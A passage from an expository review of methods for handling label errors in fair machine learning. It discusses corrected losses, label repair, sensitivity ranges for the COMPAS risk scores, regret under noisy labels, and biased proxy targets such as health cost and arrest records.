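With estimated noise rates, peer loss reduced the fairness violation in all six comparisons, and the surrogate loss reduced it in four. Wang and colleagues conclude that both methods do about as well with estimated rates as with known ones, which is roughly true of fairness but less true of accuracy. On the income data, the surrogate loss raised accuracy by five points with known rates but not at all with estimated ones. On the rearrest data with four groups, estimating the rates lowered its accuracy by seven points.

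The clearest failure is on the German credit data, where the surrogate loss raised the violation from 2.7 points to more than 11, even with the true flip rates. Wang and colleagues suggest that the dataset, with only 1,000 people, is too small. The formula supports this explanation. For men in these data it divides by 0.1, so a recorded positive counts 6.5 times as a positive and −5.5 times as a negative, and a few dozen chance flips could easily change the result.

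Peer loss scored much better on the same data, with exactly zero violation in every run when the noise rates were known, but it may have done so without telling good credit risks from bad. About 70% of the people in this dataset are good credit risks, and the accuracy was also about 70%. A classifier that approved everybody would get the same accuracy and zero violation. The results on the law data may have the same problem, because most law students pass the bar exam and accuracy hardly changed between methods.

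In a milder test on the income data, Wang and colleagues flipped only women's labels, at the same rate in both directions. When that rate was 10%, the surrogate loss increased the violation from 3.9 points to 5.2. At 40%, it cut the violation from 5.1 to 1.1. Peer loss reduced the violation at every noise level.

They also applied both methods to data with no added errors:

| Data and method | Accuracy | Violation |
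|---|---|---|
| Income, no correction | 83.8% | 0.5 |
| Income, surrogate loss | 77.0% | 3.5 |
| Income, peer loss | 81.2% | 3.8 |
| Rearrest, no correction | 65.5% | 4.5 |
| Rearrest, surrogate loss | 63.1% | 2.9 |
| Rearrest, peer loss | 65.0% | 1.9 |

When no label noise had been added to the income data, correction made the classifier both less accurate and less fair. This would be expected if confident learning mistakes unpredictable outcomes for wrong labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that correction improved fairness on the rearrest data because those labels contain more human bias. That is possible, but the improvement is weak evidence for it because they measured fairness against the same labels they suspect of bias. They warn that correcting accurate labels could increase inequality.

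### Correcting calibration

Zhang and colleagues use the flip rates to restore equal calibration, which is lost when the rates differ between groups. If a share r of the people in a group with a given score are recorded as positive, the share who are truly positive is (r − e-)/(1 − e+ − e-), so the same recorded share can correspond to different true shares in different groups.

Their theorem splits the gap in true shares between a group and the whole population into two parts. It assumes group-dependent noise and flip rates that don't make the records useless. The first part comes from differences in the recorded shares among people with the same score, and the second comes from differences in flip rates. The second part remains even when the recorded shares are identical, though it can be zero at particular scores. In the running example, it is zero only at a score of zero and grows as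 scores rise.

The exact formula is flawed because it uses a single average of the groups' flip rates at every score, although the mix of groups among the good borrowers changes with the score. Suppose equal numbers of people from A and B score 0.525, so that 52.5% of those from A and 75% of those from B would repay. B is then 11 points above the average of 64%, but the formula puts it 13 points above. The main conclusion still holds, because it follows from applying each group's flip rates separately.

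Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss to reduce the gap. The penalty measures how much knowing a person's group helps predict her true label once the score is known, a quantity called conditional mutual information. If scores are equally calibrated, knowing the group doesn't help, so the penalty is zero. They prove that a small penalty guarantees a small average gap.

Nobody observes the true labels, so the method must estimate the penalty. It trains two small helper models to predict the true label, one from the score alone and the other from the score and the group. It then uses the flip rates to convert their predictions into predictions of the recorded label, and compares those with the actual recorded labels. The penalty is how much better the second helper does than the first, corrected for label errors in the same way as the surrogate loss. Training alternates between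 the main model and the helpers. The method needs every group's flip rates, but it uses people's groups only during training.

Zhang and colleagues combined the penalty with seven losses, including the surrogate loss and peer loss. They tested it on four tabular datasets with added label errors and four datasets with real ones. For the results below, they corrupted the labels of only one group. In the two datasets with two classes, they flipped 75% of one class's labels (40% in the bar exam data). In the two with more classes, they moved 75% of every class's labels to the next class. They gave the method the true flip rates and chose the final models using correct labels. Each result lists the average calibration gap in percentage points, then the AUC.

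| Data | Correct labels | Wrong labels, ordinary loss | Wrong labels, ordinary loss plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in three bands | 0.3 / 0.85 | 4.0 / 0.73 | 3.3 / 0.74 |
| Income above $50,000 | 1.3 / 0.92 | 2.9 / 0.90 | 1.6 / 0.90 |
| Passing the bar exam | 1.8 / 0.84 | 10.8 / 0.58 | 7.2 / 0.71 |
| Violent crime in five bands | 4.6 / 0.83 | 7.5 / 0.74 | 6.5 / 0.75 |

The penalty helped on all four datasets, but it removed most of the added gap only in predicting whether income exceeded $50,000. Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of added error on each dataset, and in seven of the eight cases a model trained with this penalty had the smallest gap. Some of those models were useless. In the bar exam data, the model with the smallest gap, 5.0 points, had an AUC of 0.26, which means it usually ranked students who failed above students who passed. With estimated flip rates, the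 penalty still generally narrowed the gap but improved the AUC less.

The evidence from real errors is thin. In the datasets of online comments, everyday photographs and pictures of clothing, the gap was already below one point with an ordinary loss, so there was almost nothing to correct. The fourth dataset covers 856 high-school students, and its observed labels are biased human guesses about who would pass an exam. The ordinary loss had a gap of 5.0 points there, the same as a model trained on correct labels. The penalty reduced the gap to 4.7, a change smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 3 points. Some other losses started with larger gaps and improved more, but none ended up clearly better than the ordinary loss.

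### Repairing the labels

Corrected losses and penalties leave the wrong labels in the data, so anyone else who uses it has to correct for them again. Some researchers would rather find and fix the wrong labels.

#### Flagging suspicious records

Decoupled Confident Learning, by Li and colleagues, trains a separate model for each group and then finds the confident positives and negatives as above. It flags confident positives who are recorded as negative and confident negatives who are recorded as positive. A developer can then discard the flagged records or have people check them. The method requires each person's group, but not flip rates or labels known to be correct.

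Li and colleagues prove that the method identifies all the wrong labels and no others if both flip rates are below 50% in every group and the models' predictions are accurate enough. The accuracy condition is demanding. In its simplest form, it requires everyone in a group with the same true label to have the same predicted probability, so the inputs must in effect reveal the true label. A weaker version allows some random variation around those values.

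The running example does not meet this condition. The method would flag about 178 of B's 1,000 records, including only about 77 of the 150 that are wrong. It would also flag 90 of A's records, all of them correct. Even if an expert checked every flagged record and corrected the real errors, the lender's decisions would stay the same after retraining. The people who lose loans because of B's bad records are in the bands at 0.55 and 0.65, and the method isn't confident about either band.

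Li and colleagues' method does much better when the classes are easier to separate. They simulated 10,000 people, 30% of them in a minority group. In one version, the records listed 40% of the minority's positives as negative and 10% of the majority's negatives as positive, with a few errors in the opposite direction in each group. Their method found 82% of the minority's wrong labels, while ordinary confident learning, which uses one model for everyone, found 22%. For the majority, the figures were 76% and 72%.

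Part of this advantage comes from the design of the simulation. The inputs predict the label in almost unrelated ways in the two groups, so a single linear model fits the majority but not the minority, even without label errors. Separate models would therefore help even if the flip rates were the same. They could do worse than a shared model if a minority group had few records and its inputs predicted the label in much the same way as in other groups.

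Li and colleagues also used real data on hate speech. Kennedy and colleagues had asked annotators directly whether each post was hate speech, and about eight aspects of it, such as whether it humiliated people or incited violence. They combined the eight answers into a more careful score and removed inconsistent annotators. Li and colleagues treated the direct answers as the observed labels and the careful score as the truth. They grouped the posts by the sexuality, race or gender of the people targeted, and each group had at least 3,000 posts.

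The new method beat ordinary confident learning, Co-Teaching (another method for noisy data) and random selection in almost every comparison. It was better at finding hateful posts that annotators had labelled harmless, and it left fewer wrong labels among the records it didn't flag. The exception was posts about men, where it came second on overall performance. This is good evidence that the method can work outside a simulation, where labelling errors probably depend on more than the target group. But whether a post is hateful depends mostly on its words, so the task suits the method better than predicting repayment does. The careful score also relies on annotators, who may share some of the same blind spots.

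#### Changing labels automatically

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2024), in *Fair-OBNC*, go further and let a program change labels without human review. They start from an older method, OBNC, which trains many models on the records and takes their majority vote on each person's label. Where the vote disagrees with the recorded label, OBNC treats a larger majority as a sign that the record is more likely to be wrong, and it flips the labels with the largest majorities against them.

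Fair-OBNC goes down the same list but flips a label only if this brings the groups' recorded base rates closer together. The models don't see the sensitive attribute. The user chooses how large a difference in base rates to allow, the maximum share of labels to change, and how strong the disagreement must be to flip a label. Choosing the allowed difference means making an assumption about the true base rates. If they really differ and the user requires them to match, the method will add wrong labels to the data.

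Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested it on applications to open bank accounts, about 1% of which were fraudulent. A positive label here means fraud and is bad for the applicant. They shuffled applicants' ages so that age had no connection with fraud, which made equal base rates correct. Then they mislabelled some legitimate applicants aged 50 or over as fraudsters. The two age groups were about the same size, so one can work out roughly how many labels were still correct before any repair:

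| Share of legitimate older applicants mislabelled | Labels correct before repair | After OBNC | After massaging | After Fair-OBNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 97.5% | 75.2% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| 10% | about 95% | 77.3% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| 20% | about 90% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 92.4% |

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare Fair-OBNC with OBNC and Massaging, an older method that also changes labels to equalise base rates. Fair-OBNC did best. At the highest noise rate, it left about a quarter fewer errors than doing nothing, while the other two methods didn't help at all. These results are averages over 50 random settings. OBNC did badly because it usually changed far too many labels.

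Fair-OBNC also mislabelled some records that had been correct. At the highest noise rate, it cut the share of legitimate older applicants labelled as fraudsters from 20% to 11.3%, but raised the share among younger applicants from zero to 3.8%. Massaging left about 10% of both groups wrongly labelled. Both methods can make base rates more equal by adding errors to the group whose labels were correct, and someone checking only the recorded base rates couldn't tell this from a real repair.

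When the added errors instead labelled real fraud by older applicants as legitimate, Fair-OBNC corrected almost none of them. The errors mislabelled 20% of these frauds, and 19.4% were still mislabelled after correction. Because fraud is so rare, 99.8% of the records still had the correct label.

Models trained on labels corrected by Fair-OBNC flagged the two age groups at much more similar rates than models trained on the uncorrected labels, but caught slightly less fraud. A simple method that resamples the data until the groups have equal base rates did about as well, without changing any labels.

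#### Collecting several labels

If several people label each case, their disagreements contain information about errors that a single set of records does not. Li and colleagues cite a long line of research that uses statistical models to combine such labels. Suppose three clerks each independently misfile 30% of B's good borrowers and never list a bad borrower as good. A majority vote would still misfile 21.6% of the good borrowers. A lender who knew that the errors ran only in that direction could instead count someone as good if any clerk says so, which would misfile only 2.7%.

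The calculation assumes that the three clerks make their errors independently. If all three distrust people from the same neighbourhood, they will tend to mislabel the same people, and three labels may be little better than one.

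## The view that results should be reported as ranges

Every correction method needs a flip rate, and estimates of it can differ widely. Fogliato and colleagues applied two standard estimators to the COMPAS data to find the share of reoffenders who are never rearrested. The first assumes that a person's features reveal for certain whether they will reoffend, while the second assumes only that some people are certain to reoffend. Across four kinds of model, the first put the share at 54–55% for white defendants and 42–44% for Black defendants, and the second put it at 12–18% and 7–12%, respectively.

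Neither assumption is realistic for crime. Fogliato and colleagues instead use sensitivity analysis, which works out what could be true at each level of label error rather than picking one level. A conclusion that holds at every plausible level is not threatened by label errors, but one that a tiny number of errors could overturn should not be relied on.

### How far the true rates can be from the measured ones

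The true label here is reoffending and the observed label is rearrest. Suppose for now that the police never arrest anyone for a crime they did not commit, so the only people mislabeled are hidden reoffenders, whom the records list as not having reoffended. Let α be their share of the whole group. Since e+ is their share of the group's reoffenders, α equals e+ times the base rate.

Some hidden reoffenders have been marked high-risk (a share α1 of the group) and the rest low-risk (α0). Write TP, FP, FN and TN for the shares of the group in the four cells of the recorded confusion matrix: true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Moving the hidden reoffenders to the correct row gives the true matrix:

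| | Marked low-risk | Marked high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | FN + α0 | TP + α1 |
| Did not reoffend | TN − α0 | FP − α1 |

The true rates follow directly. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders marked low-risk, or one minus recall.

FPR = (FP − α1) / (FP + TN − α)

FNR = (FN + α0) / (FN + TP + α)

precision = (TP + α1) / (TP + FP)

Once α is fixed, the denominators are fixed too, and the only unknown is how the hidden reoffenders divide between the two columns. Putting all of them in one column and then all of them in the other gives the limits:

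(FP − α) / (FP + TN − α) ≤ FPR ≤ FP / (FP + TN − α)

FN / (FN + TP + α) ≤ FNR ≤ (FN + α) / (FN + TP + α)

measured precision ≤ precision ≤ (TP + α) / (TP + FP)

These formulas hold only if α is no larger than either FP or TN, because no cell can contain fewer than zero people. If α is larger, some hidden reoffenders have to go in the other column, and the ranges narrow slightly.

In the running example with e+ = 0.3, group B has 150 hidden good borrowers, so α is 0.15. Without correction, the lender approves 300 people, of whom 178.5 are recorded as repaying, so at most 121.5 of the hidden good borrowers can be among those approved. An auditor who knew only that 150 good borrowers were hidden would conclude that recall is between 36% and 60%, the false positive rate between zero and 24%, and precision between 59.5% and 100%. The true figures are 51%, 9% and 85%.

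These ranges are wide, but they can still show that a measurement is wrong. In the version with a careful and a careless firm, the lender approves 200 people and the auditor measures a recall of 41%, but the range for true recall is 29% to 40%. She can therefore tell that her measurement is too high without knowing anything about the two firms.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, as used in Broward County, Florida, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who were not rearrested, it had marked a much larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants as high-risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had marked a much larger share of white defendants as low-risk. Critics, including the company that made COMPAS, replied that unequal error rates don't show bias. They pointed out that, for both races, precision was similar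 and a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest.

Several researchers then proved that a score can't in general satisfy both sides when rearrest rates differ between groups. In ProPublica's data, the rates were about 39% for white defendants and 51% for Black defendants. Many people concluded that the gaps in error rates resulted from this difference and would shrink or vanish if the groups reoffended equally often.

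Fogliato and colleagues checked this by supposing that the groups do reoffend equally often and that the police simply miss more of the white reoffenders. That requires α = 0.12 for white defendants, meaning that about 23% of white reoffenders escape rearrest. Applying their formulas to ProPublica's counts gives these ranges:

| | White, measured | White, if α = 0.12 | Black, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
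| False positive rate | 23% | 5–29% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 37–60% | 28% |
| Precision | 59% | 59–94% | 63% |

Even in the most favourable case, error rates for white defendants differ substantially from those for Black defendants. Equal reoffending rates would not have eliminated the gaps.

Whether the gaps between white and Black defendants grow depends on what share of the hidden white reoffenders COMPAS had marked high-risk. By the conditions given earlier, if that share is above 23%, the actual false positive rate for white defendants is lower than measured, which widens the gap in false positive rates. If the share is below 52%, their actual false negative rate is higher than measured, which widens the gap in false negative rates.

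Both gaps grow between 23% and 52%, and outside that interval one grows while the other shrinks. Fogliato and colleagues prove that, for any α, the gaps can't both shrink as long as the classifier marks recorded positives as high-risk more often than recorded negatives.

They report that most placements of the hidden reoffenders make the disparities larger than measured. This is clearly true of the false positive rate. For the false negative rate, it is true of only about half the possible placements, though probably the likelier half. If white reoffenders escaped arrest purely at random, the false negative rate for white defendants would stay at 48%, their false positive rate would be about 16%, and their precision would be about 77%. The rough equality in precision that defenders of COMPAS relied on would therefore also disappear.

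### Calibration and the Pennsylvania data

The other defence of COMPAS was that it is equally calibrated across races. It passes the usual statistical test, which checks whether race helps to predict rearrest once the score is known. But if 4% of white defendants reoffended without being rearrested, COMPAS would fail the test under some assumptions about which defendants they were. At 7%, Fogliato and colleagues find that it might fail under every such assumption.

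A second test, which compares rearrest rates at each of the ten score levels, is even more fragile. Just 20 hidden reoffenders, fewer than 1% of the white defendants, would make COMPAS fail if they all had a score of 8. It would take 30 if they couldn't be concentrated so heavily at one level. Because so few wrong labels can reverse a pass, passing is weak evidence that COMPAS is calibrated. Failing because of 20 people would not mean that COMPAS is badly miscalibrated, though, since a failure only shows that a difference is too large to be explained by chance.

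Label errors can also make a well-calibrated score look biased. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's risk tool appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues did not have the tool, so they trained their own score on the Commission's records of people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. That score also appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. They calculated that it would take 1,001 white reoffenders whose reoffending went unrecorded, or 6.9% of all white reoffenders, to account for the apparent overestimate.

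The natural repair would be to lower white offenders' scores. But if the police miss 7% of white reoffenders in roughly the pattern that the calculation requires, the scores are already right, and lowering them would introduce a bias in favour of white offenders. If α is above about 0.13, the current scores might underestimate white offenders' risk.

### Arrest as a proxy

The analysis assumes that there are no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants contain no errors. Fogliato and colleagues call both assumptions implausible and use them only to keep the presentation simple.

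Dropping the second assumption leaves the formulas unchanged, because each group's range depends only on that group's records and its own α. But comparisons between groups become less certain. If 10% of the defendants of each race were hidden reoffenders, the range for the false negative rate would be 38–58% for white defendants and 23–40% for Black defendants. The ranges barely overlap, so the rates could be equal only if nearly all the hidden white reoffenders had high scores and nearly all the hidden Black reoffenders had low scores.

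Dropping the first assumption can reverse a conclusion. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) presents software that finds such ranges automatically and reproduced the COMPAS results exactly. Fawkes and colleagues then assumed the opposite kind of error, in which every reoffender is caught but some of the people arrested are innocent. Correcting for these false arrests can only lower precision from the measured figure, whereas correcting for hidden reoffenders can only raise it. They think this version is less realistic for COMPAS, but it shows how much the ranges depend on which errors the analyst allows.

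The evidence on arrests does not settle which race has more people who reoffend without being arrested. Police seem to miss more white offenders for drug crimes, but they may miss more Black offenders for violent crimes. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines about 3.5 million violent offences that police recorded in 16 American states. Police made an arrest in 56% of cases with a white offender and 42% of cases with a Black offender. The gap was large for robbery (36% against 19%) and small for rape (27% against 25%).

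Much of the difference came from where people lived. In Memphis, where 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were Black, 26% of these assaults led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, where 57% of the offenders were Black, 54% led to an arrest. Within each area, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. The errors in arrest records therefore depend on place and type of crime as well as race, and a single flip rate for each race would not capture this variation.

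Police records also leave out crimes that nobody reports. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, used a national survey of victims to account for these crimes. They estimate that the police learn of about half of all violent offences and make an arrest in about a fifth of all violent offences. Racial differences tended to be small after they accounted for the circumstances of the crimes. These figures count offences, not people. Someone who commits several offences has several chances of being caught, so the share of reoffenders who are never arrested must be smaller than four-fifths. But it could easily be larger than the few per cent that was enough to change the results of the calibration tests.

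### Which people are misjudged

A range for a whole group doesn't show which members the classifier gets wrong. Nagaraj and colleagues argue that a model can do well on average under label noise while exposing individuals to a "lottery of mistakes". They measure this with a quantity called regret.

A developer who checks a model's predictions against recorded labels may count a correct prediction as an error or an error as correct. Either mistake is called regret. When there are two possible labels, regret occurs exactly when the recorded label is wrong, because every prediction matches one label and not the other. A person's expected regret is therefore the probability that their recorded label is wrong, given their features and that label.

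In group B of the running example, this probability is zero for anyone listed as a good borrower, since there are no upward flips. For someone listed as a defaulter, it is

0.3p / (1 − 0.7p)

which is 2% in the lowest band, 27% in the band at 0.55 and 85% in the highest. Of B's 1,000 records, 150 are wrong, but all 650 people listed as defaulters are in the lottery.

Correcting the loss does not show which labels are wrong. In the band at 0.55, the correction gives the right number of bad loans, 45, but does not identify which 16.5 of the 61.5 supposed defaulters would have repaid.

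#### Retraining on plausible datasets

Nagaraj and colleagues estimate which predictions are least reliable by retraining the model on many versions of the data, any of which might be the correct one:

1. Use the flip rates and the base rate to calculate the probability that each person's label is wrong.
2. Flip labels at random with those probabilities.
3. Discard the result if the share of flipped labels is more than 10% above or below what the flip rates imply.
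4. Train a new model on the altered data.
5. Repeat many times, and record how often each person's prediction disagrees with the label they have in that version.

The last number, called ambiguity, is high for people whose label or prediction keeps changing. A developer can drop or recheck their records, and a hospital can have the model abstain on uncertain cases and leave them to a doctor.

They tested this on five medical datasets with between 3,456 and 62,916 patients. Most of the tasks were to predict death, for instance among intensive-care patients whose hearts were failing. They treated the original labels as correct, relabelled 5%, 20% or 40% of the positives as negative, and trained models with and without the surrogate loss of Natarajan and colleagues. These are the results for logistic regression, a simple linear model, with 40% of positives relabelled:

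| Data | True error: uncorrected / corrected | Regret, either way | Patients in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, first source | 41.0% / 24.3% | 19.7% | 69.3% |
| Heart failure, second source | 34.9% / 20.1% | 19.8% | 69.8% |
| Lung cancer | 43.0% / 31.1% | 19.7% | 69.9% |
| Intensive care, 12 countries | 33.2% / 19.4% | 19.5% | 69.5% |
| Intensive care, United States | 44.2% / 33.9% | 19.6% | 69.6% |

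Correcting the loss greatly reduced the number of wrong predictions but did not change regret. This is expected, because regret depends only on how many labels are wrong, and the correction doesn't change the labels. More strikingly, when only 5% of positives were mislabelled, regret was 2–3%, but more than half of the patients in every dataset had a label that might be wrong.

Correction did change the kind of regret. In the first heart failure dataset, the measured error rates and regret imply that correction reduced the share of all predictions that looked right but were wrong from about 16% to about 5%. It also raised the share that looked wrong but were right from about 3% to about 14%. A doctor would probably prefer this, since she is more likely to double-check a prediction that looks wrong.

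Ambiguity was useful both for filtering training records and for deciding when to abstain. In the second heart failure dataset, with 40% of positives mislabelled, dropping the most ambiguous fifth of the training records gave 14.9% lower error on correct labels than dropping records by the model's own confidence. With 20% mislabelled, abstaining on the most ambiguous 40% of patients reduced the error on the rest by 6.6% more than abstaining by confidence. However, the patients in the abstention test already had noisy recorded labels. A new patient usually has none, so the hospital would have to rely on how often the retrained models disagree with one another.

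The method also needs a correct account of the noise, which the experiments supplied. If the flip rates are wrong, the plausible datasets will be too. Because the flips did not depend on group, the results don't show how regret differs between groups. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) extend the idea to predicted probabilities, where the uncertainty comes from chance in how each case turned out. They find that regret is often higher for some groups. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) divides this kind of regret for decision trees into uncertainty within a fixed tree and uncertainty about the tree's shape.

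#### The worst case for each person

Flipping labels at random gives a probability for each person. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, instead ask whether any allowed set of label changes could reverse a person's prediction. For linear models, they can answer this exactly by finding the training labels that most influence that prediction and changing those first.

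| Share of labels that may be wrong | Income predictions that could flip | Mortgage predictions that could flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.9% | 6.1% |
| 1% | 49.3% | 38.7% |
| 2% | 76.7% | 66.3% |

These figures mean that a developer who can promise only 99% accurate labels can't guarantee half of the income predictions. The search picks a different 1% of the labels for each person, so no single set of errors would reverse all of those predictions.

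The result also depends heavily on which errors the analyst considers possible. When Meyer and colleagues allowed only white people's positive labels to be wrong, more than 60% of income predictions were robust even with 12% of labels changed, compared with none when they allowed any label to be wrong. In four of the five states they studied, predictions for men were consistently more robust than predictions for women, sometimes by over 20 percentage points.

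### Whether a range can guide a decision

A court has to detain or release a defendant, and a wide range may not help it choose. COMPAS has a measured AUC of 0.69 for white defendants, but with α = 0.12, Fogliato and colleagues can say only that the true figure is between 0.51, barely better than guessing, and 0.84. They acknowledge that their ranges are wide. Fawkes and colleagues trained a classifier on income data to satisfy equalized odds, then allowed for 5% wrong labels and 5% of people missing from the data. Their audit could not rule out a violation of any size, up to the largest value the measure can take.

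One reply is that the extremes of the range are unlikely, because they occur when every hidden reoffender is on the same side of the cut-off. Fogliato and colleagues simulated cases in which the chance of being caught rises or falls smoothly with the risk of reoffending, and the hidden reoffenders always included both high-risk and low-risk people. An analyst can therefore add assumptions to narrow the range. For example, if errors are random within a group, measured recall is exactly right for that group. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption gives false security, so they recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time. Readers can then see which assumption produces the conclusion, which they can't do from a single corrected number.

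Outside data can narrow a range too. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) estimates fairness measures when no dataset contains all the necessary variables, a different problem from wrong labels but one with a similar solution. In its experiments, the ranges always contained the true value, but they also allowed for many unrealistic possibilities that further information could have excluded. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) use a Bayesian method to put ranges on how COMPAS scores would differ if a defendant's race, age or sex were different, since the data don't determine this either.

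A range can also be enough to make most decisions. Suppose the lender in the running example knows only that e+ in group B is between 20% and 40%. For any value in that range, applicants in the top four bands should get loans and those in the bottom four should not. The exact value affects only the decisions for the bands at 0.45 and 0.55. The lender can decide 800 of the 1,000 cases immediately and have staff look at the other 200. This would not work for a university with a fixed number of places, which can't admit every doubtful applicant.

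The lender still needs a reason to believe the range of 20% to 40%, and it can't get one from the records alone. If the errors are clerical, it could check the original paperwork for 100 randomly chosen people in B who are listed as defaulters. It would expect to find about 23 good borrowers among them. Allowing for sampling error, that would put e+ between roughly 22% and 37%.

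## The view that the target, the inputs or the data should change

When a hospital predicts medical bills to find its sickest patients, the bills can be accurate and still be a poor measure of illness. Checking paperwork can reveal clerical errors, but it would not fix this problem. Some researchers therefore want developers to address it before training, by predicting a different outcome, choosing the inputs more carefully or collecting different data.

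### Health cost as a proxy for health need

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used. The algorithm predicts a patient's total medical costs for a year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race as an input.

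The study used the scores and health records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%. At the threshold for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

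The algorithm looked fair as a predictor of cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients, so the scores were not equally calibrated for illness. Predicting cost more accurately would not have closed this difference in calibration. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other things that can keep sick people from getting care, including transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices.

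To measure the effect of this gap, they simulated a programme without it. They replaced the healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the top 3% rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. We shouldn't expect any algorithm to match this increase, because the swaps used patients' actual health in the year being predicted.

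Retraining gives a better idea of what is possible. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data that differed only in the outcome they predicted, then looked at the top 3% of scores:

| Outcome predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but the new model was worse at finding expensive patients. Whether that is a loss depends on the programme's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost is reasonable if the aim is to save money. But they point out that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and don't lower costs overall, so an insurer might do better to predict avoidable costs, such as emergency visits.

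Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health. The new target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* puts the reduction at 84%. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* reports a similar result using a measure of how easily a model can learn about each group. On that measure, Black and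 White patients at high predicted risk differed significantly when the target was cost but not when it was chronic conditions. Differences remained among lower-risk patients.

#### Whether the new target is biased too

Hospital records usually list a chronic condition only if a doctor has diagnosed it. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, cite an estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured Americans with diabetes. If Black patients are less likely than equally sick White patients to be diagnosed, a model that predicts recorded conditions will still understate their needs, though probably by less than one that predicts cost. The blood pressure and blood sugar readings are reassuring because they don't depend on a diagnosis, but they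 exist only for patients who were tested.

The hospital already had a better target in its files, so changing it was fairly easy. But no court has a record of undetected crimes, and a bank can't look up job security or honesty. The consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* are more modest. Under them, the documentation of a health dataset should state who chose the labels and how, and flag labels at high risk of bias. The paper gives health cost as an example of a proxy.

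### When an extra input makes predictions worse

A developer who has to use a biased label may get better results by removing an input. In the earlier example of the careful firm and the careless firm, if the lender deletes the field that shows which firm each person used, Group B's approval rate rises from 20% to 30%, its recall from 32% to 51% and its precision from 80% to 85%. The firm helps to predict what is recorded about a borrower, but it has nothing to do with whether she repays.

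Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give a general rule about leaving out features. Leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true label if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, the feature is unrelated to the true label, or rises with the observed label but falls with the true label, or the reverse. The rule assumes that the feature affects predictions linearly.

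The proof looks at how much the feature changes each person's prediction. Call this change the adjustment. Among people with the same other inputs, the adjustments average zero, and adding the feature changes the average squared error on the true label by

average of (adjustment²) − 2 × average of (adjustment × true label)

The first term is always positive, so adding the feature can reduce the error only if the adjustments go up and down with the true label. If they move in the opposite direction, the second term makes the error even larger.

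The formula also implies a stricter test than the rule about signs. Suppose a one-unit increase in the feature raises the prediction by c, while the true label rises by b on average. The change in error is then proportional to c(c − 2b), so even when b and c have the same sign, the feature increases error if b is less than half the size of c.

#### Policing

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' main example is neighbourhood, in models that predict arrest as a proxy for crime. It is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose that two areas have 100 residents each, and that in each area 50 people commit an offence every year and 50 never do. Each year the police catch 60% of the offenders in the first area, which they patrol heavily, and 20% in the second. After one year, the residents fall into four sets:

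| Area and record | People | Share who will offend next year | Share the police will arrest next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed, arrested | 30 | 100% | 60% |
| Lightly policed, arrested | 10 | 100% | 20% |
| Heavily policed, no arrest | 70 | 29% | 17% |
| Lightly policed, no arrest | 90 | 44% | 9% |

A clean record is better evidence of innocence where the police catch more offenders. People with clean records in the heavily policed area are therefore less likely to offend than those in the other area, but nearly twice as likely to be arrested. Adding area as an input to a model that uses only past arrests raises its AUC for predicting arrests from 0.69 to 0.74, but lowers its AUC for predicting offences from 0.70 to 0.65.

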